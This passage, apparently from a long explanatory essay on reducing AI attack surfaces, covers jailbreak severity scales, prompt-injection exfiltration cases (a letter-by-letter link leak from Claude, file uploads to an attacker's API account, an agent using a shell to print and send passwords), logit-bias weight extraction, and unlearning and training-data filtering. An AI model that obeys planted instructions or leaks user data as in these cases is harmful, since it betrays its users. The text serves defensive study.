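The first two scores measure damage and the last two measure how little effort an attacker needs. Anthropic adds the scores, whereas Manadhata and Wing would divide damage by effort, but both methods use much the same quantities. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. The quality of the answers affects the capability gain, because an attacker who gets ten answers and needs an expert to pick out the good one has gained less. Assessors may raise the resulting level, for instance if combining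 the jailbreak with another makes it more dangerous, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then would have given an attacker a capability no other tool provided. Today every scanner detects it, so the same finding would be rated CJS-0.

A *universal* jailbreak, which works across many requests, allows more damage than a narrow one. Most attacks involve several steps, and a jailbreak that works for only one step leaves the attacker stuck at the next. The think tank CNAS (2026) says that testers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences over 1,700 hours and found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. A count of successful jailbreaks would not distinguish between the two kinds.

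Other developers may adopt a similar scale. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed one modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the scale grades jailbreaks by the capability gained, their scope and how easy they are to deploy.

### Answer quality after a jailbreak

A jailbroken model may stop refusing but give a bad answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of quality in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Instructions for a bomb are hard to grade, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as maths and biology. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals and graded the answers. The jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92 percent, so an attacker who got past the refusals could still end up with a mostly useless model.

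This protection has weakened as models have improved. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five biology benchmarks. More capable models lost less accuracy when jailbroken. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all the jailbreaks. Losses were larger on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, and preliminary tests of agents also showed substantial losses.

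The two studies used different models, questions and jailbreaks, so the 92 percent can't be treated as the start of a trend. The comparison among the five Claude models is better evidence, though it covers only one developer's models. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute, also got past deployed safeguards with no meaningful loss of quality. The researchers conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse when they argue that the model is safe. When scoring damage, an engineer should assume that a jailbroken model is as capable as the original unless tests of that model, jailbreak and task show otherwise.

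### Guesses, catastrophes and combinations

Any damage score depends on somebody's judgement, and the people making that judgement may have an interest in the result. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen when his organisation, FAR.AI, reports a jailbreak, but dispute its severity. MATRA's scores also depend on choices that are easy to miss. In the OpenClaw case, the impact table rates accidental damage to booking records as moderate, but the risk calculation uses high, the rating for a deliberate attack. With the moderate rating, the read-only account would lower the risk from 4 to 2 instead of from 6 to 3, so the recommendation to use one holds under either rating.

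Rare catastrophes are a harder problem for any method that adds up harm. Suppose the firm lets the assistant pay invoices, and the engineer gives emptying the bank account a damage of 1,000. The assistant's total rises to about 3,833, and removing the email tool no longer changes it. MATRA avoids this by making "high" the top grade, but then a leaked customer list and the end of the company can get the same rating. Anthropic intends each of its levels to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were four, one jailbreak at level 4 would be as serious as 64 at level 1, so adding up the level numbers would greatly understate the level 4 jailbreak. Listing catastrophic outcomes separately and deciding about each one is safer than including them in a total.

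Scoring actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them, such as reading the firm's mail and then fetching a web page. Wang and colleagues give an example with only one kind of action. An attacker asks a data agent for the total tax paid in all regions, and then for the total in all regions except North. If North has only one taxpayer, the difference is that person's tax bill, although the agent's rules allow both questions. In the researchers' tests, sequences of permitted questions like these succeeded 8 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the open-source agent.

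An engineer cannot score every combination of actions when a system has many tools. The office assistant's four actions form only 15 combinations, but 40 tools would form about a trillion, even ignoring the order of the steps. Starting from the harm, as MATRA does, makes the task manageable because the engineer only has to ask which actions could together cause a particular leak. The engineer may still fail to think of the right route.

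Damage scores also go out of date when the model improves. On an ordinary computer, an account's permissions limit the harm an attacker can do with it, and an attacker with enough skill can already reach that limit. With an agent, the harm also depends on whether the model can finish the attacker's task. If the firm replaces the model in the office assistant, the engineer should therefore rescore its actions, even if its tools and permissions stay the same.

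## Cutting the tools and channels a deployed model exposes

Howard wanted Windows to ship with features turned off if most customers didn't need them. A firm that runs a language model can do much the same, because it controls the harness even if it cannot change the weights. But any feature it removes may be one that a user wants. Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven dimensions, including their data sources, tools and memory, and conclude that a more flexible agent generally has a larger attack surface.

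### Removing a tool or narrowing its arguments

In June 2026, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that removes several tools. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it switches off Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and limits browsing to cached pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker cannot send data out in a web address. However, users get stale or missing search results. OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most people and does not guarantee that it stops every leak.

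A developer can also keep a tool and restrict what the model may pass to it. Anthropic let Claude's web-fetching tool visit only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched, so Claude could not build an address containing stolen data. Willison describes how Ayush Paul got around this in 2026 with a website that offered one link for each letter of the alphabet. The site told Claude to spell out the user's name by following links, and the site's owner could read the name from the sequence of requests. Each visit revealed one letter, or at most $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits, so a short name took only a few visits. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched, which closed the leak but made ordinary browsing harder.

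A list of approved domains fails to prevent data theft if an attacker can receive data through any of them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, could send data only to listed domains, but the list included Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor planted instructions containing an attacker's API key, and the agent uploaded the victim's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Salesforce's list included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received the data.

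### Read-only access and confirmation

If the office assistant can read the calendar but not edit it, an attacker cannot use an invitation to send data to an outside guest, but the secretary has to enter every meeting by hand. A read-only tool can still supply data that an attacker sends out through another tool.

Requiring confirmation keeps the tool available but takes the user's time and attention. Anthropic paid 1,053 developers to work with a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6 percent of them refused it. Anthropic calculated that Claude Code's automatic check would have blocked 89 percent of these commands. People may be more careful with their own computers than in a paid study, but a firm should not consider a channel closed because it has a confirmation button.

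Developers often exempt actions that look harmless from approval. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, could email the user's own inbox without approval. An attacker could have it send a message containing an image from an outside site, and when the user opened the message, data went to that site.

### Showing a tool only when the task needs it

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose hiding risky tools until the current step requires them. They call their method *Risk-Aware Causal Gating* (RACG). Searching and reading are low-risk, reversible changes such as moving a file are medium-risk, and actions that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer money are high-risk. The attack surface at any step is the number of medium- and high-risk tools the model can see. A weighted version adds up

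$$\sum_{i \in V} \text{risk}(i), \qquad \text{risk} = 0,\ 1 \text{ or } 4$$

where $V$ is the set of visible tools and the values are for low, medium and high risk. Iyer and Babu justify the 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step cost more than two medium ones. In fact 3 would do, but they report that the exact value does not affect their results.

The harness keeps a set $s$ of facts established so far. Each tool $i$ has a set $R_i$ of facts it needs in order to run and a set $\alpha_i$ of facts that authorise its use. A medium- or high-risk tool can become visible only if

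$$R_i \subseteq s \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha_i \subseteq s$$

For sending email, $\alpha_i$ contains the fact that a trusted source has confirmed the recipient. The tool must also be the next step on the best route to the user's goal. RACG scores each route by its number of steps plus $\lambda$ times its total risk, and chooses the route with the lowest score. With $\lambda = 2$, a single high-risk step scores $1 + 2 \times 4 = 9$, so the harness chooses a safe route of six steps instead. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the risky step scores 3, so the harness chooses it, but then blocks the task because the step isn't authorised.

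To test the method, Iyer and Babu built RiskGate, a benchmark with 100 simulated tools for calendars, email and files. In 80 of its 182 tasks, a risky tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. They planted three differently worded injections in each of these, making 240 attacks. Instead of a language model, they first used a simple program that obeys an injection whenever it can see the tool:

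| Tools the program can see | Risky tools per step | Weighted count | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 95.00 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request | 2.66 | 7.77 | 100% |
| Those that could run at this point | 1.51 | 4.74 | 75% |
| The next one on the shortest route to the goal | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% |
| RACG with $\lambda = 2$ | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% |

The program completed every task under all five methods, so hiding tools did not reduce task completion. With $\lambda = 0.5$, RACG still stopped every injection, but the program completed only 89 percent of the tasks.

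The counts are a poor guide to safety. Matching tools to the request removed about 90 percent of the risky tools but stopped none of the successful attacks, because the tool the attacker wanted was still visible. The last two methods have nearly the same count, but one let through a quarter of the injections and the other let through none. An engineer needs to know both how many tools are visible and which ones are visible when the model reads untrusted text.

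Iyer and Babu repeated the comparison between the last two methods with seven language models: three Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and three of Amazon's Nova models. Every model called the targeted tool in 25 percent of attacks under the shortest-route method and in none under RACG. All seven completed every task that required an authorised risky action, but they used about 17 percent more tokens on average with RACG.

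The test's design makes the identical results less impressive. Iyer and Babu wrote a dangerous shortcut into 25 percent of the 80 tasks, so a 25 percent rate means that every model called the tool whenever it was visible. The test forced models to pick a tool where their interface allowed it, which may be why none of them avoided the shortcut. RACG's rate is zero by design, since a model cannot call a tool that the harness won't run. RACG has not yet been tested on anyone else's benchmark.

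RACG also requires that only a trusted step, such as user confirmation, can set the authorising facts. When Iyer and Babu let injected text write a false authorisation into $s$, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 25 percent, the same as without the gate.

Iyer and Babu acknowledge that RACG does not prevent misuse of an authorised tool or check the tool's arguments. In one of their tasks, the user asks the agent to answer an email from Dana. Reading that email confirms the recipient and unlocks the sending tool. If Dana's email contains an injection, the model has the hostile text and the sending tool at the same time. The firm would still have to restrict the reply to Dana's address and have someone check its contents.

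### Closing a data source and forbidding combinations

The firm could instead let the assistant read email only from approved senders. Most strangers then could not reach it by email, but the staff would have to read messages from new customers themselves. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the assistant can do.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one prevents the theft. Willison notes that companies usually fix such flaws by closing the outward channel. But users who connect tools from several makers can combine all three features themselves, and no single maker can prevent it.

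Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as human approval. The office assistant has all three, and the firm could remove any one:

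| Removed | What changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail, documents and web pages only from approved sources | Staff handle everything from strangers |
| B | It cannot see the firm's mail, documents or calendar | It can no longer summarise the morning's mail |
| C | It acts only after a person approves, or sends only to trusted recipients | Staff check its work or contact outsiders themselves |

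An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts on the open web without private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition of changing state, because the trifecta had covered only data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", since an agent without private data can still do harm. One of Meta's researchers replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as those in a test environment. Meta nevertheless changed the label to "lower risk". With that reading of B, the rule holds but is harder to apply, because the developer has to decide which systems are sensitive.

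Critics also point out that many useful agents need all three properties, so they again require human approval, with its weaknesses. Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning blindly and that an agent with only two properties can still give false answers. Counting by session is also difficult. The assistant's memory can carry a stranger's text from one session into the next, so the firm has to count the memory under A too.

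### Dropping an interface setting

Developers who call a model through a programming interface can use settings that ordinary users never see, and some of these help attackers. Carlini and others demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the few likeliest tokens, but it also let developers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens. An attacker could add the same large bias $B$ to a few tokens to push them into the returned list. If $z_i$ is the original score of token $i$ and $p_i$ its new probability, the bias cancels out:

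$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (z_i + B) - (z_j + B) = z_i - z_j$$

The attacker recovers the relative scores of the whole vocabulary by repeating this with other tokens. Each set of scores is the model's final weight matrix multiplied by a shorter list of internal numbers. With scores from enough prompts, the attacker can use linear algebra to find the length of that list and, up to a change of coordinates, the matrix itself.

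OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The extraction is much cheaper when an attacker can set a logit bias and see token probabilities in the same request, so a provider can offer both features but forbid using them together. Developers who steer a model with the bias then lose a way to check its effect.

Anthropic's removal of *prefilling* is a less clear case. Developers could once write the opening words of Claude's answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this for skipping introductions, enforcing a format and keeping a character consistent. Claude 4.6 models reject prefilled requests. ProAndMax, in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, complained that the change came without a transition period and broke existing code. Safety researchers also use prefilling in their tests.

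Removing prefilling reduces the attack surface, because it let an attacker write the first few tokens of an answer, the tokens that safety training affects most. Some users assumed Anthropic removed it for this reason, and one wrote that Anthropic had said so. But the entry in Anthropic's migration guide only lists replacements, such as structured outputs, so the motive remains uncertain.

Anthropic did give a reason for a later restriction. Its interface returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which developers send back with the next message. A user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning, then use that text to train another model. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface now checks whether the text before a block has changed. The check applies to all users of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts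 created since 31 August 2026 on several other models.

Honest developers also edit earlier text, for example to shorten a long conversation or change the available tools. A harness that hides and reveals tools as RACG does may therefore need a separate beta feature to change them mid-conversation. Not every withdrawn setting is a security measure. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* also announces that developers can no longer force the model to use a tool or turn off its reasoning, and gives no security reason for either change.

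### A shell among the tools

These cuts achieve much less if the agent keeps a general tool such as a *shell*, which runs any command the operating system accepts. Google's coding agent Antigravity blocked its file-reading tools from opening certain files, including one where developers keep passwords. In an attack that PromptArmor demonstrated in November 2025, a web page contained hidden instructions to collect the passwords. The model couldn't open the file with those tools, so it used the shell to print the contents. It then sent them through its browser, whose list of approved sites included one where anybody can record incoming requests.

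RACG's weighted count would hide this problem. A shell counts as one high-risk tool and adds 4, the same as a tool that can only send email. If an engineer added a shell to RiskGate's tools and removed every other risky one, the weighted count with all tools visible would fall from 99 to 4. An attacker could still use the shell to delete files and, if the shell had network access, to send data out.

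Removing the shell would make most coding agents useless, and limiting it to approved commands helps only if none of those commands can run other programs. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a second package to fetch files before running the tests. The step looks routine, but the second package could steal every file the agent can read. For coding agents, Willison recommends giving the agent only passwords for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gets little of value. The firm can also run the shell in a sandbox that cuts it off from the network and other files.

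## Removing capabilities from the model itself

A firm can remove its assistant's email tool, but the model keeps what it learned in training. A user who wants instructions for a weapon can ask for them without any tools. Developers have therefore tried to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, much as programmers delete unneeded features. Deleting code has a longer track record, with mixed results.

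### Compiling a smaller Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has more than 11,000 configuration options. Distributors such as Ubuntu switch on nearly everything because they do not know what their customers will run. Attackers benefit from this. A flaw from 2010, for example, let ordinary users take control of a machine through a type of network socket that hardly anyone used.

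Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues (2013), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, built a tool that records which parts of the kernel run while a machine does its normal work, then compiles a kernel with only the options those parts require. To measure the effect, they listed every function that an attacker can reach through a chain of calls, stopping wherever the kernel checks for a privilege the attacker lacks. If $F$ is the set of these functions, the attack surface is

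$$\sum_{i \in F} \mu(i)$$

where $\mu(i)$ can be the number of lines in function $i$, or 1 if the function had a published flaw in the previous seven years and 0 if it did not. For a web server, the results were:

| Measure | Ubuntu's kernel | Tailored kernel | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source files compiled | 8,670 | 1,121 | 87% |
| Lines of code, counting the whole kernel | 6,080,858 | 895,513 | 85% |
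| Lines within reach of a local user without privileges | 2,403,022 | 425,361 | 82% |
| Functions with a past flaw, counting the whole kernel | 848 | 338 | 60% |

The server answered requests about as fast as before. In a second test, on a workstation that shared files, the tailored kernel left out the socket type with the 2010 flaw. The last row shows a smaller reduction than the others, perhaps because known flaws are biased towards heavily used code, as in the Windows 8 study.

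The recording missed eight options that the machines needed to work properly, so the researchers had to add them to a list by hand. A local attacker could still reach more than 400,000 lines of code.

### Debloating and reusable fragments

Attackers can also use code that has no flaw. After hijacking a program through a flaw elsewhere, they can chain together short pieces of its machine code, called *gadgets*, to do what they want without adding any code. *Debloating* tools, which automatically remove code that a user does not need, often came with the claim that fewer gadgets meant better security.

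In *Is Less Really More?*, Brown and Pande (2019) compared 21 cut-down versions of common programs with the originals. Every cut-down version had fewer gadgets, but at least a third of the gadgets in each were new. When a programmer removes lines of code, the compiler arranges the remaining instructions differently, which creates new gadgets. The cut-down version of the archiving program tar had 84 percent fewer gadgets than the original, but 57 percent of the gadgets it did have were new.

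An attacker needs gadgets that cover every kind of operation in an attack. The cut to tar helped because its gadgets covered fewer kinds than before, but in four of the 21 cases they covered more. The most heavily cut version of libcurl, a library for transferring files, had 40 percent fewer gadgets, yet they covered 10 of the 11 kinds of operation that a practical attack requires, up from 9.

Debloating often breaks the program. Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023), in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, ran ten tools on 20 programs. On the more complex programs, only 22 percent of attempts produced a version that could complete a performance test. Across all the programs, 90 versions passed that test. Closer testing found crashes or errors in 25 of them, and 39 of the remaining 65 still had features that the tool was supposed to remove. That left 26 versions, or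 13 percent of all attempts, that worked and no longer had the unwanted features.

Security barely improved by most of the researchers' measures. But in 109 of the 136 versions the tools produced, no gadget stayed at its old address, so an attack written for the original program would fail, although an attacker could still write a new one.

The kernel tool did better partly because it used switches that Linux's programmers had already built, while the debloating tools had to work out for themselves which code belonged to a feature. Code that either kind of tool actually removes cannot run, and a method for removing knowledge from a model has to be judged against that standard.

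### Hiding knowledge and testing whether it is gone

Refusal training does not meet this standard. A developer shows the model dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them, which teaches it to withhold the answers. O'Brien points out in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the knowledge stays in the weights, and that anyone who can fine-tune the model can get it back.

*Unlearning* is an attempt to go further by changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge or skill. The simplest methods run training in reverse, making the unwanted text less likely instead of more likely. Others interfere with the numbers inside the model. *Circuit breaking*, for example, trains small additions to the weights with two aims. On harmless text, the internal numbers should stay as they were. On text about the unwanted topic, the new list of numbers $h'$ should be at right angles to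 the old list $h$, so that

$$h' \cdot h = 0$$

and later layers can no longer use what $h$ contained.

After unlearning, a model that answers every question about a topic wrongly may still have the knowledge in a form that is hard to elicit. Researchers check this with a *relearning test*, in which they fine-tune the model on the topic and measure how quickly its ability returns. The fine-tuning text can also teach the model something new, so the best comparison is with a model never trained on the topic. If the unlearned model improves much faster than that model, its weights still held most of the knowledge.

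Later researchers often cite *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) as evidence that fine-tuning can recover supposedly unlearned information. Newer tests support this and show that the fine-tuning text need not cover the forbidden topic. When researchers fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, it soon regained its knowledge of dangerous biology. A firm that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents could accidentally undo the protection.

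### Filtering documents before training

Developers can remove text about a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns the information and cannot reveal it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list telltale terms and flagged every document that contained at least two. Their strict filter deleted all the flagged documents, 8.42 percent of the main training set. A milder version passed some of them to a second program that judged the text as a whole. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

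The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

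In the relearning test, the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the topic, more than ten times what the best unlearning methods could withstand. Training on Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models.

Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small language model to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the trained model's score on a test of such knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing gives 25. Measured from that baseline, the reduction is

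$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

with no significant loss in the other subjects tested. But the unfiltered model was less than nine points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove, and the team did not test relearning.

Choosing a filter was also difficult. A larger model with written instructions was the most accurate at sorting artificial test documents, but when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real training data, the finished model's harmful score rose slightly. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike the real ones.

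### Filtering single tokens

Removing a whole document from the training data because of a few dangerous sentences also discards its harmless text, but keeping the document leaves those sentences in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, which is closely related. An article about a football club, for example, might lose only the medical tokens in a paragraph on a player's knee surgery.

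A classifier marks the medical tokens. In one version, the model still reads them, but training does not adjust the weights to predict them. The other version also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Both versions leave the rest of the article in the training data.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They measured the loss by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. At the largest size, it would need about 1/7,000 of the computing power used by the model trained with placeholders, and about 1/30 of that used by the model trained with document filtering. The gap widened as models grew, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion weights is small by current standards.

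The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. In a chat, they answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Token filtering was ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

### Weights set aside for deletion

All filters miss some text, and with ordinary filtering the model learns from whatever gets through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, describes an alternative called *Selective Gradient Masking* (SGTM), in which the model learns the unwanted subject in a part of the network that the developer can later erase.

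Before training, the developer reserves a small share of the weights in each layer, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, and leaves the rest, $\theta_{\text{retain}}$, for everything else. Training then treats a text according to its label:

| Label | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | The text changes only the reserved weights |
| Certainly harmless | The model has to predict the text with the reserved weights set to zero |
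| Unsure | Ordinary training, in which any weight may change |

When training ends, the developer permanently sets $\theta_{\text{forget}} = 0$. Erasing these reserved weights does little damage to the rest of the model because the training described in the second row of the table prepares it to work without them.

The method tolerates mistakes in the labels. Once the labelled texts have concentrated the subject in the reserved weights, unlabelled texts on the same subject mostly change those weights too. The researchers showed this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens, so the share that leaked into the remaining weights was

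$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

With a filter, the share is 100 percent by definition. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. This would be useful because a few hundred poisoned documents can affect a large model about as much as a small one, so filters would have to become more accurate as models grow.

In a more realistic test, the team removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on the English Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it until it predicted biology articles as well as a model that had been free to learn from all of them:

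| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment too | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Erasing the reserved weights was therefore about as thorough as never showing the model the articles. SGTM's small lead over the first filter may not mean much, because its model was also slightly worse at everything else. Matching the general knowledge of an ordinary model took 5 to 6 percent more computing power. Shilov and colleagues used tiny models and measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help anyone do harm.

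### Three differences from deleting code

An engineer can trace which functions in a kernel call each other, and so remove a sound driver without touching the file system. Skills in a finished model share weights and can't be traced this way, which is why SGTM has to impose a boundary between subjects before training starts. Where to draw that boundary is still a matter of judgement. Chen and colleagues found that an aggressive weapons filter did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology.

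The successful experiments all removed a body of facts or a language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Some models trained without toxic text were easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. A skill such as breaking into computers may be hard to remove for a similar reason, since much of it is ordinary programming.

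A second difference is that an attacker can supply the missing knowledge to a language model in the prompt, whereas sending a program a description of a deleted feature does not restore it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. An agent with a search tool could find such a text itself.

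Circuit breaking did block this, because it disrupts the model's handling of the topic wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering therefore covered more attacks than either alone. But every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstracts. They note that a person who can look up the text may not gain much from a model that repeats it. This is reassuring for simple facts, but less so if the model can combine ten papers into a plan the person could not have made.

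The third difference is that a capable model might work out what the developer removed. Developers deliberately keep general chemistry and biology in the training data, and experts derived many of the dangerous facts from those subjects. No experiment described here shows a model working out removed facts. The nearest case is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Rathi and Radford recall that its training text was meant to be English, but it picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. GPT-2 learned that French from text left in the data, though, rather than deducing it. The 6.9-billion-weight models in *Deep Ignorance* are much weaker than a model that can do research, so their ignorance is poor evidence of what such a model could reconstruct after filtering.

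### Fewer ways in or less harm

Tailoring a kernel removes entry points. Once the unused socket type is gone, a call to it fails and an attacker has to start somewhere else. Filtering a model's training data doesn't remove any entry points. The same text still goes through the same function, and a jailbreak can still stop the model from refusing, but the attacker then gets a poor answer. EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* gives the example of a model that never refuses questions about bombs but does not know how to make one.

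The experiments support this second effect much better than the first. Filtered models failed exams on the missing subject, and hostile prompts did little to improve their scores when the models could not compare answer choices. The evidence conflicts on whether filtering makes a model easier or harder to jailbreak. Safety training sometimes worked less well on models that had seen little toxic text, perhaps because a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did.

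Removal therefore mainly reduces the numerator of the damage-effort ratio, by lowering the weight given to what a jailbroken model can provide. It also adds some effort, since an attacker has to find the missing text or retrain the model. But it reduces the damage only from attacks that depend on the missing knowledge. A stranger who wants the office assistant to forward the sales figures needs a model that can read, follow instructions and write an email, and the firm can't remove those skills because its ordinary work depends on them.

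### Models with public weights

Removing a capability is most valuable when a developer publishes the weights, because missing knowledge is one of the few protections that remain after someone downloads the model. The developer of a private model can screen requests, block accounts and correct mistakes later. Anyone who downloads a public model can switch off the screening and train away the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

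How long a capability stays removed depends on how hard it is to relearn. The 10,000 training steps in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which is little computing power, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get. Making the WMDP questions and documents, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000, and real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need.

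OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of a public model's training data, according to the model's documentation, which is quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025). According to EleutherAI, no company that reports such filtering has explained how much text it removed or how much difference this made, so outsiders cannot compare the companies' models with the ones in the experiments.

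A developer that keeps its weights private can still offer the removed capabilities to trusted users. With SGTM, the developer could save a copy of the model before erasing the reserved weights, then give vetted researchers the full copy and everyone else the reduced one, both from a single training run. A developer could also filter the training data and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material. Neither arrangement works for a publicly released model, because the attacker chooses what to add to it.

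Filtering one public model also does little good if people can download an unfiltered one that is just as capable. The benefit is greatest when the filtered model is more capable than other public models, and it shrinks if a competitor later releases an unfiltered equivalent.

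## Isolating the model as browsers isolate web pages

A web browser has the same problem as the office assistant, because it has to take in material from strangers to be useful. Web pages also contain scripts, which the browser runs when the page opens. Browser makers now assume that their code has flaws and that a hostile page will sometimes take over the part of the browser that displays it, so they limit what the page's author can do next.

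### From one program to one process per site

The *same-origin policy* stops a script on one page from reading data from a page with a different origin. An origin is the combination of scheme, host name and port in a page's address (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*). A stranger's page therefore can't read a bank page open in another tab. The policy covers only automatic transfers, so the user can still copy text from one page to the other by hand.

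A policy like this is only as reliable as the code that enforces it. Early browsers ran as one program with all of the user's permissions, so a single flaw, for example in the image decoder, could let a page's author read files or install malware. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes a browser in two parts. The *renderer* parses pages, decodes images and runs scripts inside a *sandbox*, which blocks direct access to the user's files. The *browser process* stores cookies and saved passwords and handles the network and the operating system. The renderer can reach anything outside the sandbox only through the browser process.

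Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, applies this division even to the small icon that a website shows in its tab. The browser process downloads the icon but passes it to a renderer for decoding, and the renderer returns a plain grid of pixels. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the image decoder then gets control of a renderer instead of the whole browser.

Barth and colleagues checked the design against 54 flaws from the previous year that let attackers run code in Internet Explorer, Firefox or Safari. They judged that 38 of these, about 70 percent, would have been in Chromium's renderer, where the sandbox would have contained them. Another 11 would have been in the browser process. Most of those 11 came from poor checks on requests to the operating system, which more sandboxing would not fix.

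The sandbox protected the user's computer better than the user's accounts. One renderer could hold pages from several websites, so an attacker who took it over could act as any of them and steal their cookies. The problem became more serious as people moved private data onto websites. Then researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. A script could use them to read other data in its own process even if the browser had no flaws.

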